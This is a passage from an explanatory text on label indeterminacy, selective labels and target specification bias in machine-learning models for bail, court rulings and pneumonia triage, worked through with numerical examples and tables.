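The same gap appears elsewhere in law. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call a label indeterminate if somebody's intervention affected the outcome and nobody can know how the case would otherwise have ended. They took the idea from medicine. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. Likewise, nobody learns how a court would have ruled if the parties settle, or what an appeal court would have decided if the loser accepts the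 judgment. Leaving such cases out doesn't solve the problem, because people don't settle or appeal at random.

If nobody appealed a decision, the dataset lacks the appeal's result, even if that result would have been obvious. H. L. A. Hart made a different point, that the law may contain no answer to some questions.

Steging and Zbiegień used fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test how much this matters. They took the Grand Chamber's view as the target, which made the ordinary Chambers' rulings uncertain labels. They trained a language model on nine versions of the labels. One version kept the Chambers' rulings, and another used only Grand Chamber cases. Others used the individual judges' votes, for example by recording a violation if even one judge voted for it.

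For one case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when a single vote was enough and 0.02 when training used only unanimous Chamber decisions. This was one of two cases shown as illustrations, so the typical difference may be much smaller. The models also predicted poorly. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, the two versions trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 19 and 23, and the rest scored between −6 and 5. Even those differences are unreliable, because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases.

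An unappealed Chamber ruling is binding, as Steging and Zbiegień acknowledge. Its label is therefore indeterminate only for a user who wants to know how the Grand Chamber would have ruled.

### Five ways to label a detained defendant

The next year, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied bail in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, using 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. They first had to decide which labels were indeterminate. Refusals of bail clearly were, but in many cases the judge had set an amount that the defendant did not fully pay. Over 99% of those defendants came to court, typically from jail, so the pair called these labels indeterminate too, though one could object that the judge had technically granted bail. The choice matters because people who can't pay make up about a third of pretrial detainees in the United States.

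They compared five ways of handling the indeterminate cases. To see how the methods differ, we can divide the 100 defendants from the first example by whether they had missed court before.

| | Defendants | Released | Missed court after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier missed date | 50 | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Earlier missed date | 50 | 20 | 8 (40%) |

Each method gives its own answer to how many of the 100 would miss court if all went free.

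| Method | Treatment of the 40 detained defendants | Estimated rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | All "appeared" | 12% | All would have come voluntarily |
| Detention as failure | All "missed court" | 52% | The judge was right about every one |
| Observed cases only | Left out | 20% | Judges in effect detained people at random |
| Weighting | Left out, but similar released people count for more | 25% | The file holds everything that affected both release and behaviour |
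| Nearest neighbour | Each gets a label from similar released people | About 25% | People with similar files behave alike |

Weighting works by letting released defendants stand in for detained ones. The court released 40 of the 50 people with no earlier missed date, so each counts as 50/40 = 1.25 people. It released only 20 of the other 50, so each of those counts as 2.5. The weighted number of missed dates is

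$$4 \times 1.25 + 8 \times 2.5 = 25$$

The method also needs every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. If judges detain everyone accused of murder, there are no released murder defendants whose outcomes can be used to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved.

The nearest-neighbour estimate is based on giving each detained person the label of one similar released person. If the label instead came from a majority vote among many similar people, all 40 would count as appearing, because most released people in both groups appeared. This change in method would halve the estimate to 12%.

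No one can check these assumptions against the records. Perhaps the judge released people with an earlier missed date only if a relative in the courtroom promised to bring them back. The 30 who stayed in jail might then have missed court 70% of the time if released, rather than 40%, which would make the overall rate 34%. The records would be the same in either case if nobody wrote down who had a relative present.

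In Pennsylvania, a model's score on released defendants did not help in choosing a method. Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method, and all scored about 10 or 11 on the scale described above. Yet the methods produced markedly different predictions, and switching methods changed the predictions more than switching model types did. The exception was weighting, whose predictions were almost the same as those of models trained only on observed cases. That could mean the judges' selection of whom to release mattered little, or that the file lacked the information needed to correct for it.

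The pair suggest that the recorded labels could give a lower bound on the failure rate, and that counting each detention as a failure could give an upper bound. In the example, the range is 8% to 28% for people with no earlier missed court date and 16% to 76% for the others. Because these ranges overlap, the records don't show that the second group is riskier without some further assumption.

The choice of method also has legal consequences. Keeping the recorded label treats people whom guards brought to court as if they had come voluntarily. Treating detention as failure assumes that past judges' forecasts were correct, and if judges then detain similar people because of the model's predictions, those detentions count as failures in the next dataset. A defendant can't easily challenge either label, because nobody can prove that they would have come to court if released.

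### Correct records of the wrong situation

Even a complete set of error-free outcomes may not answer a decision-maker's question. The philosopher Eran Tal gives an example from the 1990s, when Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network did well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program trained on the same data, with rules people could read, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors explained that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them.

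Suppose 15% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care but only 5% die with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts actual deaths perfectly will rank the asthma patients as the safest. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would send home the patients who most needed to stay.

The labels recorded every death correctly, but under the care patients actually received, while doctors wanted to know the risk if everyone received the same care. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this mismatch target specification bias. It differs from using costs as a proxy for health, because the label does record the right kind of event, though under the wrong conditions. More data from the same hospital would not help, since its doctors would keep giving asthma patients extra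 care.

Tal recommends learning from metrology, the science of measurement. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists don't treat even the best atomic clock as perfectly accurate. They vary conditions such as the density of the atoms, and use theory and statistics to predict how the clock would behave at zero density.

Differences between judges allow a similar extrapolation. In the New York example, going from 70 releases to 90 added 6 missed court dates, or 3 for every 10 additional people released. At that rate, releasing all 100 would give 21 missed dates. But physicists have well-tested theories about their clocks, and no comparable theory covers the last 10 defendants, who might be much riskier than the 20 before them. The records are consistent with any total from 18 to 28.

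One objection is that machine learning finds patterns in the actual world, so a model that matches reliable labels should count as accurate. Tal replies that labels only stand in for the variable people want to predict, which seems right for a tool that guides decisions. Tal also claims that decision-makers typically want to predict what would happen under different decisions, but this is less convincing for some diagnoses. Whether a bone is broken now does not depend on what the doctor does next, and a good scan can show it. Tal points out that doctors test some groups of patients later or less often than others. This does distort ordinary hospital records, but giving everyone the same scan would fix that.

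The argument also means that "would miss court if released" is an incomplete target. Whether a defendant would miss court may depend on whether the court sends a text message the day before or demands a deposit. Tal asks developers and decision-makers to state which conditions they are holding constant, which requires knowing the courts or hospitals as well as the data.

### Five ways a label can miss its target

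*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) brings these five problems into one framework, which first separates decisions that can change the outcome from those that can't. Guessing how many jellybeans are in a picture doesn't change the number, so only measurement error applies. Decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment change what happens next, so the other four problems apply too.

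The table applies their five categories to bail and considers which remedies could help.

| Problem | Example | More readings or better experts | Randomised release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The record shows a missed date, but the defendant was in hospital | Can correct wrong records | No help |
| Intervention effects | Jail or a money deposit changes whether the person appears | No help | Shows the average effect of each option tested |
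| Selective labels | Nobody sees what a detained person would have done if free | Only adds guesses | Supplies outcomes for a sample |
| Selection bias | Judges release some groups more often, so the data over-represent them | No help by themselves | Removes it among the people randomised |
| Confounding | The judge sees a supportive relative whom the file doesn't mention | Helps if someone records what the judge saw | Removes it among the people randomised |

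When ten judges say whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court, their answers are forecasts that cannot be checked against an outcome. Researchers could test how well the same judges predict whether released defendants appear, but judges who do well on that test might still predict poorly for detained defendants.

Better judges can make the data less useful. A perfect judge would detain everyone who would miss court and release everyone else. Every released defendant would then appear, and a model trained on observed outcomes would predict that nobody misses court. A court that replaced the judge with this model would release everyone.

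In the example where 40 of every 100 defendants are detained, the court could estimate the missing outcomes by releasing a random 100 of the people it would normally detain. If 35 of them missed court, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. The possible range for the share of all defendants who would miss court if everyone were released would then narrow from 12–52% to roughly 22–30%. The experiment would measure risks for groups, but it would not show what any particular detained defendant would have done.

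Detaining people at random would be indefensible, and releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous would be hard to justify. An experiment limited to borderline cases is more plausible, but it would provide no outcomes for other cases. The near-random assignment of judges gives similar information without a new experiment, but it also covers only some cases, those of people whom some judges release.

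Researchers can also randomise whether judges see a risk score. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large field trial that did this and found that the scores had little effect on detention. Such a trial tests whether a tool changes decisions, but it does not by itself show how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

Randomisation cannot show whether missed court dates are the right thing to predict. Guerdan and colleagues recommend testing a model on several related outcomes, as the New York team did with different categories of crime. They also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child welfare tools, in which one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of missed court dates would still not distinguish someone who fled the state from someone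 whose bus was late. Recording why each person missed court would fix that, but the court would still have to decide how much risk of a missed hearing justifies keeping someone in jail.
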